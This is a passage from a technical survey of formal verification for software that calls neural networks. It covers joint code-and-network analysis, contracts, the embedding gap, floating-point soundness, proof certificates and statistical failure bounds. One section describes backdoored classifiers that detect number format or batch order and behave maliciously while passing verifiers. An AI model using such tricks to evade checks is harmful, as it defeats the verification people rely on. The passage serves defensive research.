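In the first two rows, the analysis with DeepSymbol proved 93% of the 233 possible start cells on the small map and 83% of the 549 on the large one. Neither network analysis is always better. On the ring, Eran proved slightly fewer cells to reach the goal than DeepSymbol did, but it proved another 71 to be free of crashes, while DeepSymbol proved another 6.

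In the last three rows, the vehicle may take any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25. The nine confidences add up to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.25 at once, but the analysis uses upper bounds on them, and more than three of those bounds can exceed 0.25. The number of proved cells on the large map falls from 455 to 109. Some of the cells that are no longer proved may be dangerous and others may be false alarms, but the published counts don't separate the two.

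Worse networks led to fewer proofs. The networks in the table collected more than 70% of the maximum reward in training. Christakis and colleagues also tried moderate networks, which collected about 50%, and poor ones, which collected about 30%. On the large map, however, the analysis ruled out crashes from more cells with the poor network than with the moderate one. The researchers suspect this is because training punished crashes more than getting stuck, so a network learns to avoid walls before it learns to reach its destination. They also tried to prove arrival, because a vehicle that never moves would pass the crash test.

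They also tested a safety feature. Before each move, the program simulates up to three further moves, and if the simulation predicts a crash, the program reverses the acceleration that the network chose. With a moderate network on the small map, this let the analysis prove some cells that it couldn't prove before. The average time per start cell rose from 28 minutes to 107, but the network's share fell from 45% to 11%, which is about 12 minutes in both cases. Almost all the extra time went on the conventional code, even though the feature calls the network more often.

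### When ranges are not enough

The car in the cross-wind is a much smaller program than Racetrack, but the same method with interval-like domains fails on it at once. Suppose the network has learned the ideal formula, c(x, y) = y − 2x, where x is the current reading and y the previous one. After the first step, the position is in [−1, 1] and the reading in [−1.25, 1.25]. The previous reading was 0, so the network returns something in [−2.5, 2.5], which becomes the new velocity. In the second step, the wind is in [−2, 2], and adding up the ranges puts the position in

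[−1 − 2.5 − 2, 1 + 2.5 + 2] = [−5.5, 5.5]

which is well off the road. In reality, the second position is always between −1.5 and 1.5, because the network steers against exactly the drift that the ranges count as a danger. The analyser knows how far the car may have drifted and how hard the network may steer, but not that the two go together.

Boxes wouldn't help, since it combines ranges but cannot express sums of variables. The proof needs a fact that links the network's output to its inputs, such as −1.25 < c(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25. The transfer function allows this, provided that the network analysis can produce such a fact and the program's domain can express it. Polyhedra, another of Crab's domains, can express it. But this fact is the contract from the pen-and-paper proof, so a joint analysis precise enough to verify the car has to infer the contract automatically.

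In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues described language support for verifying systems with embedded networks as a nascent field. Other researchers have tried different ways of analysing the code and the network together.

### Turning the network into C

A single software verifier could analyse the whole program if the network were ordinary code too. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c make this possible by turning a trained network into a C file, in which the weights are arrays of constants and the layers are multiplications and additions. The verifier then has no network call to havoc, and it also checks the arithmetic that the computer will perform, including the rounding.

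Software verifiers do not yet work well on neural networks written as C code. For *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) collected 607 properties of 32 networks and common mathematical functions, and ran six leading verifiers on them. All six gave a high proportion of wrong verdicts, probably in part because they did not fully support C's mathematical library, which networks use for functions like the exponential.

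In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) expanded the benchmark to 912 tasks and gave eight verifiers 15 minutes for each task. On average, a verifier got 11% right and 3% wrong, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which the benchmark's makers help to develop, solved 162 tasks and made no mistakes. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe.

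The verifiers did best on single layers of up to ten values, where the average success rate was 42%. The rate was 3% for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, where CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks and the other seven verifiers solved none. These controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, so they are not much bigger than Racetrack's network. Each task calls the network only once, whereas a Racetrack run makes up to 50 calls with 400 lines of code around them.

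Progress has been uneven. Manino and colleagues ran each year's version of ESBMC on the new tasks. A bug made the 2022 and 2023 versions seem to prove many more programs safe, and nobody noticed it until the first benchmark came out. The 2024 version solved 162 tasks. The 2025 version solved 231 but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no mistakes.

Manino and colleagues want to give software verifiers the methods that network verifiers already use, such as linear bounds and branch and bound. A software verifier would then treat the C code generated from the network differently from the rest of the file. This would make it similar to the neuro-aware analysis, which never translates the network into C.

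### Following the loop forward

Control engineers have their own tools for closed loops. These start with a set of initial states and compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. At each step, the tool passes the current set through a network analysis and then through a model of the surroundings. The neuro-aware analysis alternates in the same way, except that it analyses C code where these tools use equations. Somebody has to write the equations, and if the real program behaves differently from them, the proof doesn't apply to it.

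*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) tests two such tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on a point moving through a square. At each step the network returns two numbers, a and b, and the point moves by 0.1a horizontally and 0.1b vertically. The point starts in a small box and must stay inside a larger one. Both tools computed 50 steps within seconds, even for a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons.

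NNV failed to prove safety for the networks with 40 and 512 neurons per layer, and JuliaReach failed for those with 512 and 1,024. In each case, the computed set was too coarse and extended outside the safe box, although Zhou and Tripakis proved by another method that the point never leaves it. Each step encloses the true set in a slightly larger one, and the next step starts from that larger set, so the excess can build up.

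A successful run covers only the steps it has computed. For the car, a 50-step proof would cover wind speeds of up to 50, and step 51 would need a new computation.

### Dividing up an invariant

To prove safety over unlimited time, Zhou and Tripakis use an inductive invariant, as in the pen-and-paper proof for the car. A person supplies the candidate invariant. For the moving point, it is the box 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95, which contains all the starting positions and lies inside the safe region. The remaining task is to prove that any point in the box is still in it after one step.

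One can write this as a single formula and give it to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Z3 took about 20 minutes for one network with 56 neurons per layer and did not finish within an hour for anything larger. Network verifiers couldn't take the formula because they didn't allow conditions that mix the network's inputs and outputs, such as x′ = x + 0.1a. Building the movement into the network as an extra layer didn't work for most of them, because they couldn't add a network's input to its output. This obstacle has since shrunk, as the 2026 verification competition included safety certificates with the physics built in.

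Zhou and Tripakis split the formula with an intermediate condition that they call a bridge:

- If the state is in the invariant and the network chooses the action, then the bridge holds.
- If the bridge holds and the surroundings respond, then the next state is in the invariant.

A network verifier checks the first statement, and Z3 checks the second. The bridge serves as a contract that the computer finds automatically.

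The bridge must record which output the network gives in each state, not just list the possible outputs. Zhou and Tripakis show why with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. The network returns −1 to count on and 1 to reset. It correctly returns −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3. If the bridge only records that the output is −1 or 1, Z3 must allow for the network returning −1 at 3, which takes the counter to 4. The interval analysis of the car failed for the same reason.

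Their algorithm finds these pairings by dividing the invariant into smaller boxes. It starts with the whole box and uses AutoLIRPA, the engine inside α,β-CROWN, to bound the network's outputs on it. Z3 then checks whether every state in the box, combined with every output within these bounds, leads back into the invariant. If so, the proof is finished. If every combination leads out of the invariant, the candidate is wrong, and the algorithm stops and reports that region. Otherwise, it halves the box along each dimension and repeats the process on the four pieces. The algorithm is not guaranteed to terminate, but it did in all their experiments.

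The experiments covered 18 networks, half of them with random noise in the movement. The algorithm proved the invariant for 17 and refuted it for one with 128 neurons per layer, taking at most about five seconds each. Both reachability tools verified this network for 50 steps, so the failure doesn't show that the point ever leaves the safe region, and a different invariant might still work.

In the car example, a machine-made bridge would be much larger than the written contract. Suppose again that the network has learned y − 2x exactly, and divide the range of each reading, from −3.25 to 3.25, into equal pieces of width h. On one square of readings, the network's output varies by 3h, and so does the quantity 2x − y that it is meant to cancel. A bridge that records only a range of outputs for each square treats the two as independent, so their sum can be as large as 3h. The contract requires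 this sum to be less than 1.25, so h must be below about 0.417, and each range must be divided into at least 16 pieces. The bridge would then have 256 squares, each with its own range of outputs, while the written contract has one inequality.

### Joint analysis or a written contract?

A joint analysis can be more precise because it only has to consider the inputs that the program can pass to the network at a given moment, while a contract's precondition has to cover the inputs from every moment. If Racetrack's network steers badly in one corner of the map, a contract for the whole map is false, so there is no proof for any start cell. The joint analysis fails only for the start cells from which the vehicle might reach that corner. The precondition could exclude the corner, but then somebody has to prove that the vehicle never goes there. However, a joint analysis is limited to the relations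 between variables that its domains can express, while a person with a theorem prover can use any relation the proof needs.

Written contracts work better for programs that run for a long time. Racetrack's 50-step limit was partly a convenience, since it lets an assertion at the end of the program check the property "reaches the goal". A program analyser can also handle endless loops, by enlarging the set of states it treats as possible until another pass through the loop adds no new ones. For the car, this would remove all limits on the wind and velocity, and the proof would depend on whether the analyser tracked the sum of wind, velocity and position. Zhou and Tripakis avoid this difficulty by having a person supply the invariant, which is often the hardest part to find.

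Retraining the network invalidates an entire joint analysis. For Racetrack, analysing one map with DeepSymbol took between 1 hour 20 minutes and almost 4 hours on a 48-core machine. This is little effort compared with writing the 1,200-line proof for the antibiotic device, since the analysis runs without human work. However, it must also be rerun after every change to the code, even if the network is unchanged. With a contract, only the half that changed needs a new proof. Zhou and Tripakis' method falls in between, because they used the same invariant for all 18 networks and recomputed only the bridge.

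The joint analysis is weakest at explaining why a program is safe or why the proof failed. Racetrack's analysis assigns each start cell one of three colours. Red may mean that the vehicle can crash or that a conversion was too coarse, and the colour alone doesn't show whether to retrain the network, fix the code or choose a better domain. A false contract usually comes with a runnable counterexample, and a true one can be read and criticised, for example by an engineer who knows that the car's sensor is sometimes off by 0.4. Bridges are readable in principle, but the largest one that Zhou and Tripakis' algorithm produced has 307 pieces.

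Joint analysis is more practical for a program like Racetrack, which has short runs, a small network and a lot of awkward conventional code, because a person would struggle to write a contract that fits the whole map. Writing a contract is worth the effort when a controller runs indefinitely and gets a new network every few months.

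## Is the network that was verified the function the program calls?

The car's contract treats the controller as a function that takes two sensor readings in metres and returns a change in velocity. Networks rarely work in metres. They learn best from small inputs of similar size, so programmers rescale the measurements first, and they often have to convert the network's output too. What the program really calls is

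u(f(e(x)))

where e is the embedding function, which turns meaningful values into the normalised numbers that the network takes, f is the network, and u is code that turns the result back into something the program can use. In the grid program, u picks the largest of the nine scores. For the car, e(x) = (x + 4)/8, which maps readings between −4 and 4 to numbers between 0 and 1, and u does nothing.

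A joint analysis covers e and u automatically, because they are ordinary code. A proof by contract has to deal with them separately.

### Three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues set out the missing step in their 2025 paper. Let ψ be the contract in metres, as before, and let ξ be a second contract, about the network alone, in normalised numbers. The proof then needs three lemmas:

1. For every function h, if ψ(h) then Φ(W(S(h))).
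2. For every network g, if ξ(g) then ψ(u∘g∘e), where u∘g∘e means applying e, then g, then u.
3. ξ(f).

Lemma 1, the system theorem, suits an interactive theorem prover, and lemma 3, a claim about one trained network, suits a network verifier. Lemma 2 suits neither, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. A network verifier can't prove lemma 2 because e and u may contain arbitrary code and values that aren't continuous, such as switches. A theorem prover can reason about such code, but somebody would first have to write ξ by hand. For an image, ξ may involve tens of thousands of inputs, none of which means much to a reader.

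Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the trouble with discrete values using a program that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. The exact precondition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but every "or" makes the verifier's search take much longer, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for the whole interval is still sound, but the verifier may return a counterexample at x = 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

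### A scaling error in the car

With the correct scaling, readings from −3.25 to 3.25 reach the network as numbers from 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the verifier checks exactly this range. Suppose the car's software computes x/4 instead. A reading of 3.25 then arrives as 0.8125, which under the verified scaling stands for 2.5, so the network steers as if the car were 0.75 metres closer to the centre than the sensor reports. Any reading below 0.375 arrives as a number below 0.09375, which the contract does not cover. These readings include all the negative ones and make up more than half of the permitted range.

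Inputs inside the verified range can also cause an accident. Suppose that both readings are 0.5, the sensor is perfect and the wind is steady. The network receives 0.125 for each reading, which stands for −3. If it has learned the ideal formula, y − 2x, it returns −3 + 6 = 3, a correction for a car on the far side of the road. The car's next position is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, which is off the road.

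All three lemmas are still true, but they are about (x + 4)/8 and the program computes x/4. Vehicle's fingerprint check doesn't catch the mismatch, because it covers the network's file, which hasn't changed. A short test drive would reveal this mistake. Dividing by 8.1 instead of 8 would be harder to spot, since it shifts a reading of 3.25 by only 0.09.

Mistakes of this kind are common. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of real bugs in machine learning code, many of which are mismatches in preprocessing, number formats, padding or array layout. The program often keeps running despite the mismatch, and a proof made for the wrong padding is still valid, but it is about a different function from the one the program runs. For the car, one remedy is to make the scaling the network's first layer. Scaling is linear, so the verifier can handle it, and the program can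 then pass in metres. This doesn't work for every embedding function, because some contain code that a network's file format can't express.

### One specification, three translations

Vehicle's answer to the embedding gap is to have the user write ψ, e and u in one file, in metres, and let a compiler work out ξ. For the car, let a and b be the network's two inputs and v its output. The readings are then x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4. Substituting these into the contract |v + 2x − y| < 1.25 shows that the network violates it if

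v + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25 or v + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75

with a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. These are the two searches that Marabou runs. An engineer who knows the road and the sensor can check the number 1.25, but would have a hard time spotting a wrong digit in 5.25. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

Vehicle also translates the specification into a loss function, whose value training tries to reduce. Ordinary training penalises wrong answers on examples, whereas this loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the contract at sampled readings, so a bracket of 1.40 gives a higher loss than one of 1.30. Training with it makes the later proof more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

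The third translation produces the file for the theorem prover. This file keeps the contract in metres and includes the definition of e. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues justify not building Vehicle into the prover by pointing out that PyTorch, the usual software for building networks, has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers supported only three.

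The user therefore has to trust Vehicle's compiler. Its links to training and verification take about 60,000 lines of Haskell, and each prover adds fewer than 1,000. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations to losses and queries preserve the specification's meaning. For the translation to provers, the 2026 paper gives a pen-and-paper argument that assumes the type-checker and some other parts of the compiler are correct. The user must also ensure that the deployed program computes the same e and u as the specification. Vehicle can't check this, because it never receives the deployed program.

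### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even with the right scaling, the f in lemma 3 may differ from the function that runs. Vehicle and Marabou both assume that the network computes with real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1.

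The order of operations matters, but a network's file doesn't specify it. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that can change the order or the operations themselves, including parallel execution, software that merges layers for speed, and libraries that choose between algorithms while the program runs. As a result, a property proved for real numbers may not hold when the program runs, and a verifier's counterexample may not actually violate the property.

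In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that a running network can violate a property a verifier has proved. They used MIPVerify, which is supposed to either prove a property or find a counterexample, to check that small changes to an image don't change the network's classification. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove this. Then they found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and added tiny random changes until the running network gave one.

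They tried this with 32 images from each of two datasets, on five ways of running the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest algorithm for graphics processors, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. All these images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two answers, so a program is unlikely to encounter one by accident.

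### Networks that detect where they are running

An attacker who can choose the network's weights can even make its behaviour depend on the arithmetic used to run it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed with real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. The paper describes image classifiers with a hidden detector for the arithmetic in use. One version of the detector is a neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Its output switches the rest of the network between normal and malicious behaviour. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

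Other detectors responded to the order of additions. One, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one. Engineers usually test networks on large batches, but a controller like the car's gives the network one input per time step, so a network could pass its tests and still fail on almost every call.

Szász and colleagues ran ten verifier configurations on their networks. None found the malicious behaviour triggered by a change of precision, and none found the malicious behaviour in the hardest network based on order. The second failure is less worrying because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, whereas the behaviour triggered by precision did occur in at least one.

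Ordinarily trained networks seem to be much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a formally verified certifier, a tool that proves that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For three ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. His search found none at the sizes of change that people normally care about.

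He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the additions. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. After the same change to a network for small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding is probably a minor risk for a company that trains its own network, but a company that downloads one from a stranger shouldn't rely on a proof that assumes real arithmetic.

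### Proofs that include the rounding

Proving slightly more than necessary allows for rounding error only if the extra margin is proved to be larger than the error. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing by itself, because an attacker can make the rounding errors as large as they like.

Murray does this for his kind of certifier. Let m be the gap between the network's highest score and another score, and let L limit how fast m can change as the input changes. If nobody may change the input by more than r, a certificate in real arithmetic requires m > L·r. Murray's version requires

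m > L·r + D

where D limits the total effect of rounding on the scores, for every input within r and not just the one in the middle. No larger L could replace D, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself.

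The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. The last two columns are for the GPU version of Eran, one of the two network analyses used for Racetrack. The two tools certify differently shaped sets of changes, so only columns for the same tool can be compared fairly.

| Test images | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | Eran, real numbers | Eran, 32-bit |
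|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST ByClass (characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST Balanced (characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

The "measurements" come from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which gives a smaller D. If the deployed network also runs in 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool loses any certificates. Murray's method correctly certifies nothing for his malicious networks. But it covers only robustness around individual inputs, so it couldn't verify the car's contract as it stands. The tool is also an unverified Python program, though its underlying theory has a machine-checked proof.

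A bound like D assumes a particular number format. More precise methods also depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds for the running network if it uses the same format, rounding and order of additions as the network. This guarantee no longer holds if the hardware can change the order from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. For a small controller like the car's, it may be easier to fix the order in the deployed code.

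Another option is quantisation, which replaces floating-point numbers with a small set of values, typically 8-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order. But quantisation creates a new network, and the old proof doesn't apply to it. If the car's controller spreads its outputs over 256 levels between −9.75 and 9.75, neighbouring levels are about 0.076 apart, and rounding to the nearest one can move an output by 0.038. The final rounding alone could turn a bracket of 1.24 into 1.278, which breaks the contract. The quantised network needs its own proof, with tools for integers instead of real numbers. Daggitt and colleagues list this as an open problem for Vehicle.

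The standard format for verification queries used to leave the arithmetic unstated. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version in which every input and output has a declared type, such as a 32-bit float, and every query has an exact mathematical meaning. Users can still choose real numbers, but must now do so explicitly. The new version also allows several networks in one query. Previously, people had to merge the networks into one file and verify that file, although no program ever ran it. A query's meaning still depends on the meaning of the network's file, and ONNX, the usual format, has no formal definition. A working group began writing one for a subset of ONNX in 2024 and hasn't announced a release date.

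### Checking the verifier's answer

Even if the scaling and the arithmetic are both right, Rocq still relies entirely on Marabou's result for lemma 3. It accepts the lemma as an axiom and can't detect whether an axiom is false. It can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a reader can at least see that the proof of the car's safety depends on a claim about the network.

A verifier can do better by returning a certificate with its answer. A counterexample is its own certificate, but showing that none exists takes more work. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a tiny network:

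- p = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
- q = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = 2q − p

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be between 4 and 5. There are two cases, depending on whether the second neuron is on. If it is off, then q = 0 and the output is −p, which is at most 0. If it is on, then q = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. The output therefore cannot be between 4 and 5.

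Marabou's certificate records the splits and, for each case, a list of multipliers. Multiplying the network's equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that can't hold within the known bounds. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. Finding the right splits and multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic, so the checker can be a much simpler program than the verifier.

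Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding mistakes too. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, which computes exactly. They proved that its central use of the Farkas lemma is correct and that splitting on a neuron misses no cases, but left a proof that the whole checker is correct to future work. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average and the Imandra one about 106 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the checker easier to verify.

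A checked certificate removes the need to trust Marabou's search, but it doesn't show that Marabou read the network's file correctly or that the program scales its readings properly. Exact arithmetic doesn't account for the deployed network's rounding either, because the certificate's equations describe a network that computes with real numbers.

George and colleagues try to close more of these gaps at once by defining the network inside the theorem prover Lean. Their framework, TorchLean, uses the same definition to run the network, train it and check certificates from outside verifiers. It can interpret this definition with real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals, so a user can state exactly which version a theorem is about. But if the network runs on a graphics processor, the fast code it runs there is outside the proof, and the user has to trust that this code matches the definition.

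## What can it mean for a network's contract to hold only approximately?

The proof about the car needs the bracket c(x, y) + 2x − y to stay between −1.25 and 1.25 for every pair of readings within 3.25 of the centre. Engineers often know something weaker. The verifier may have timed out on some readings, the deployed network may round differently from the verified one, or they may have only test results. These cases affect the proof of the program in very different ways, although the network might be called "almost correct" in all of them.

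Let P be the contract's precondition, Q its postcondition and f the network. The exact contract is that Q(x, f(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P. There are five ways to weaken it:

| Approximation | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Error margin η | For every x that satisfies P, some y within η of f(x) satisfies Q(x, y) |
| Verified region R | For every x in R that satisfies P, Q(x, f(x)) holds |
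| Failure probability β | For every x that satisfies P, the probability that the call violates Q is at most β, over the call's own randomness |
| Failure rate ε | If x comes at random from a distribution D, the probability that x satisfies P and f(x) violates Q is at most ε |
| Confidence 1 − δ | With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of test data, the failure rate computed from those data is a correct upper bound |

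For the car, an error margin of 0.1 means the bracket always stays between −1.35 and 1.35. The approximations can also occur together. For example, tests on a random sample give both a failure rate and a confidence.

### Failure probability and failure rate

Failure probability and failure rate are easy to confuse because both are percentages, but they differ in the order of "for every input" and "with probability". A failure probability of 1% means that, for each permitted input, the call goes wrong at most 1% of the time. A failure rate of 1% allows the network to go wrong every time on certain inputs, provided that the distribution D rarely produces them.

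In *A program logic for union bounds*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016) attach a failure probability to Hoare triples. A triple with index β is valid if, from every starting state that satisfies the precondition, the program violates the postcondition with probability at most β. They designed the logic for programs that make random choices, such as one that adds noise to a statistic to protect people's privacy. With one standard setting of the noise, the published number differs from the true one by more than 4.6 with probability about 1%. This holds whatever the true number is, because the program draws new noise each time.

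The car's controller always returns the same number for the same two readings, so the probability that it violates the contract on those readings is either 0 or 1. If this probability must be at most 1%, or any other β below 1, for every permitted pair of readings, it has to be 0 for all of them, which is the exact contract again. A claim that a deterministic network is 99% accurate therefore always refers to a failure rate, which depends on D.

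When a program calls the network again after a failure, a language model that samples its reply may do better, but the car's controller will repeat its mistake.

A deterministic network can have a failure probability if the call includes a random sensor. For example, when the car is at 2.9, the contract might hold for most sensor errors and fail for a few. Calculating this probability requires knowing how likely each error is at every position, but the car's model only limits errors to at most 0.25.

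### 99% of which inputs?

Suppose the car's network satisfies its contract except when both readings are 2.6 or more. The permitted readings form a square with sides of 6.5, and the readings that fail form a smaller square in one corner, with sides of 0.65 and 1% of the area. If D is uniform over the whole square, the failure rate is 1%. If D comes from calm days when the car stays within a metre of the centre, the rate is 0%. If D comes from a car that drifts close to one edge, the rate could be 100%.

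The way the car drives also affects the network's inputs. Engineers may collect test readings while a conventional controller drives, but a new network will steer differently and receive different readings, so a failure rate measured on the old readings doesn't apply to the new ones.

How often a contract holds also depends on which inputs are counted. In *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, Bastani (2021) gives the example of a network that should detect people in images. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 images contain a person and the network misses the person in 10 of those. The statement "if there is a person, the network detects them" is true of 990 images, or 99%, because it is trivially true of the 980 images without people. But the network detects the person in only half of the images that contain one. Bastani calls the first figure an implication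 guarantee and the second a conditional guarantee. The conditional figure is more informative about rare dangers, but estimating it reliably requires enough examples of them.

Usually nobody knows the true failure rate, so engineers estimate it. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that combines formal proofs with tests in a simulator. From n random tests, the tool computes a bound by a standard statistical method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. If no test fails, the bound on the failure rate is

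ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If a network passes 1,000 independent random tests without a failure, we can say with 99% confidence that its probability of violating the contract on an input drawn from the same distribution is at most 0.46%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure.

The 99% confidence means that if many teams each ran 1,000 random tests and computed a bound, at least 99% of the teams would get a correct one. It is not the probability that the next call succeeds. A team can't tell whether it is among the unlucky 1%, whose networks may be much worse than their bounds suggest. The 99% confidence no longer holds if a team keeps testing until the result looks good. Vin and colleagues' tool avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance.

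They apply these bounds to whole simulated runs rather than single calls, so D includes the inputs that the loop itself produces. This avoids the problem of using test readings from another controller, but the guarantee covers only finite runs in the simulator.

A system with a low failure rate can still be unsafe, as the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks show. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range. When the two aircraft were also closing vertically, 100 batches produced an average of 0.07 unsafe encounters each, so at least 93 batches contained none. In the unsafe encounters found this way, the system's own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second. By working backwards from collisions, they found an unsafe encounter at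 964 feet per second. A team that had run a single batch would probably have reported no failures and a correct, very low bound on the failure rate, but a claim that the system never causes a collision would have been false.

### Slack in the car's proof

An error margin is easier to use in a proof because it covers every input. But the car's original proof has no slack, so an error of η can put the car almost η beyond the edge of the road.

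With η = 0.02, the car could be at 3.015. If the sensor then errs by 0.25, the reading is 3.265. This is outside the contract's precondition, so the network may return anything, and the induction stops. The proof now guarantees safety only until the first such reading, rather than forever.

Errors don't build up from one steering decision to the next, because each decision starts from two sensor readings. If the verifier also checks readings up to 3.25 + η, the same induction proves that the car never strays more than η beyond the edge, however long it drives. But in a program that tracks its position by adding up a network's outputs, 100 errors of η could add up to 100η.

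Proving that the car stays on the road itself requires some slack, which a more accurate sensor can provide. If the sensor is never off by more than 0.2, its errors contribute at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the car stays within 1.25 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.85 of the centre. The proof then holds for any η up to 0.15.

| Change to the original car | Furthest position with the exact contract | Slack for η | Largest reading if η uses all the slack |
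|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Sensor error at most 0.2 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 3.20 |
| Wind shift at most 0.9 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| Road edges at ±3.15 | 3.00 | 0.15 | 3.40 |

The wider road allows readings of up to 3.40, but the verifier has only checked readings up to 3.25. The slack from the wider road can be as useful as the better sensor only if we also verify the contract on the wider range.

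There are two ways to make room for an error. One is to strengthen the network's contract, for example by proving a limit of 1.10 instead of 1.25. The deployed network may then differ from the verified one by up to 0.15 and still satisfy the original contract. The other is to weaken what the code needs, for example by buying the better sensor and proving the system theorem again with a limit of 1.40. In general, the proof works if

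limit proved for the network + η ≤ limit that the code needs

Vin and colleagues use the standard term "refinement" for the relation between such contracts. One contract refines another if it covers at least the same inputs and guarantees at least as much.

The bound on η needs a proof too. Rounding the controller's output to 256 levels adds an error of up to 0.038, which is well within 0.15, but rounding inside the network adds further error. Errors in the inputs also use up slack. Suppose the software divides by 8.1 instead of 8 when it scales the readings, and the current and previous readings are 3.2 and −3.2. The network then receives numbers that stand for about 3.11 and −3.21. It satisfies the contract for those readings, but 2x − y is now 9.43 instead of 9.60. This difference of about 0.17 exceeds the slack, so a scaling error of just over 1% could let the car leave the road.

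### When the code branches on the network's answer

In the car's program, an error of η in the network's output moves the next position by exactly η, because the code only adds the output to other numbers. Other code can amplify the error. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows how to prove limits on this amplification. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing its input by d changes its output by at most K·d. If the code after a network call is K-Lipschitz, the network's error η causes an error of at most Kη in the final result.

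Branches are the most common reason why a program isn't continuous. A tiny change to the input can send the program down a different branch, and the two branches may give very different results. Chaudhuri and colleagues' rule for proving that an if-statement is continuous has two parts. Each branch must be continuous, and the branches must agree wherever a tiny change can flip the condition. One of their examples is

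```
if x > 2:  x = x / 2
else:      x = -5*x + 11
```

The condition can flip only at x = 2, where both branches give 1, so the program is continuous. The branches have slopes ½ and −5, so the program is also 5-Lipschitz. If the 11 were a 12, the second branch would give 2 at x = 2, and the result would drop to about 1 as soon as x rose above 2.

Their analysis proved 11 out of 13 well-known algorithms continuous, including several that sort lists and find shortest routes, although these algorithms contain many branches. If every number in a list changes by at most d, every number in the sorted list also changes by at most d. For shortest routes, only the length is continuous. If road lengths change slightly, the length of the shortest route changes slightly too, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads.

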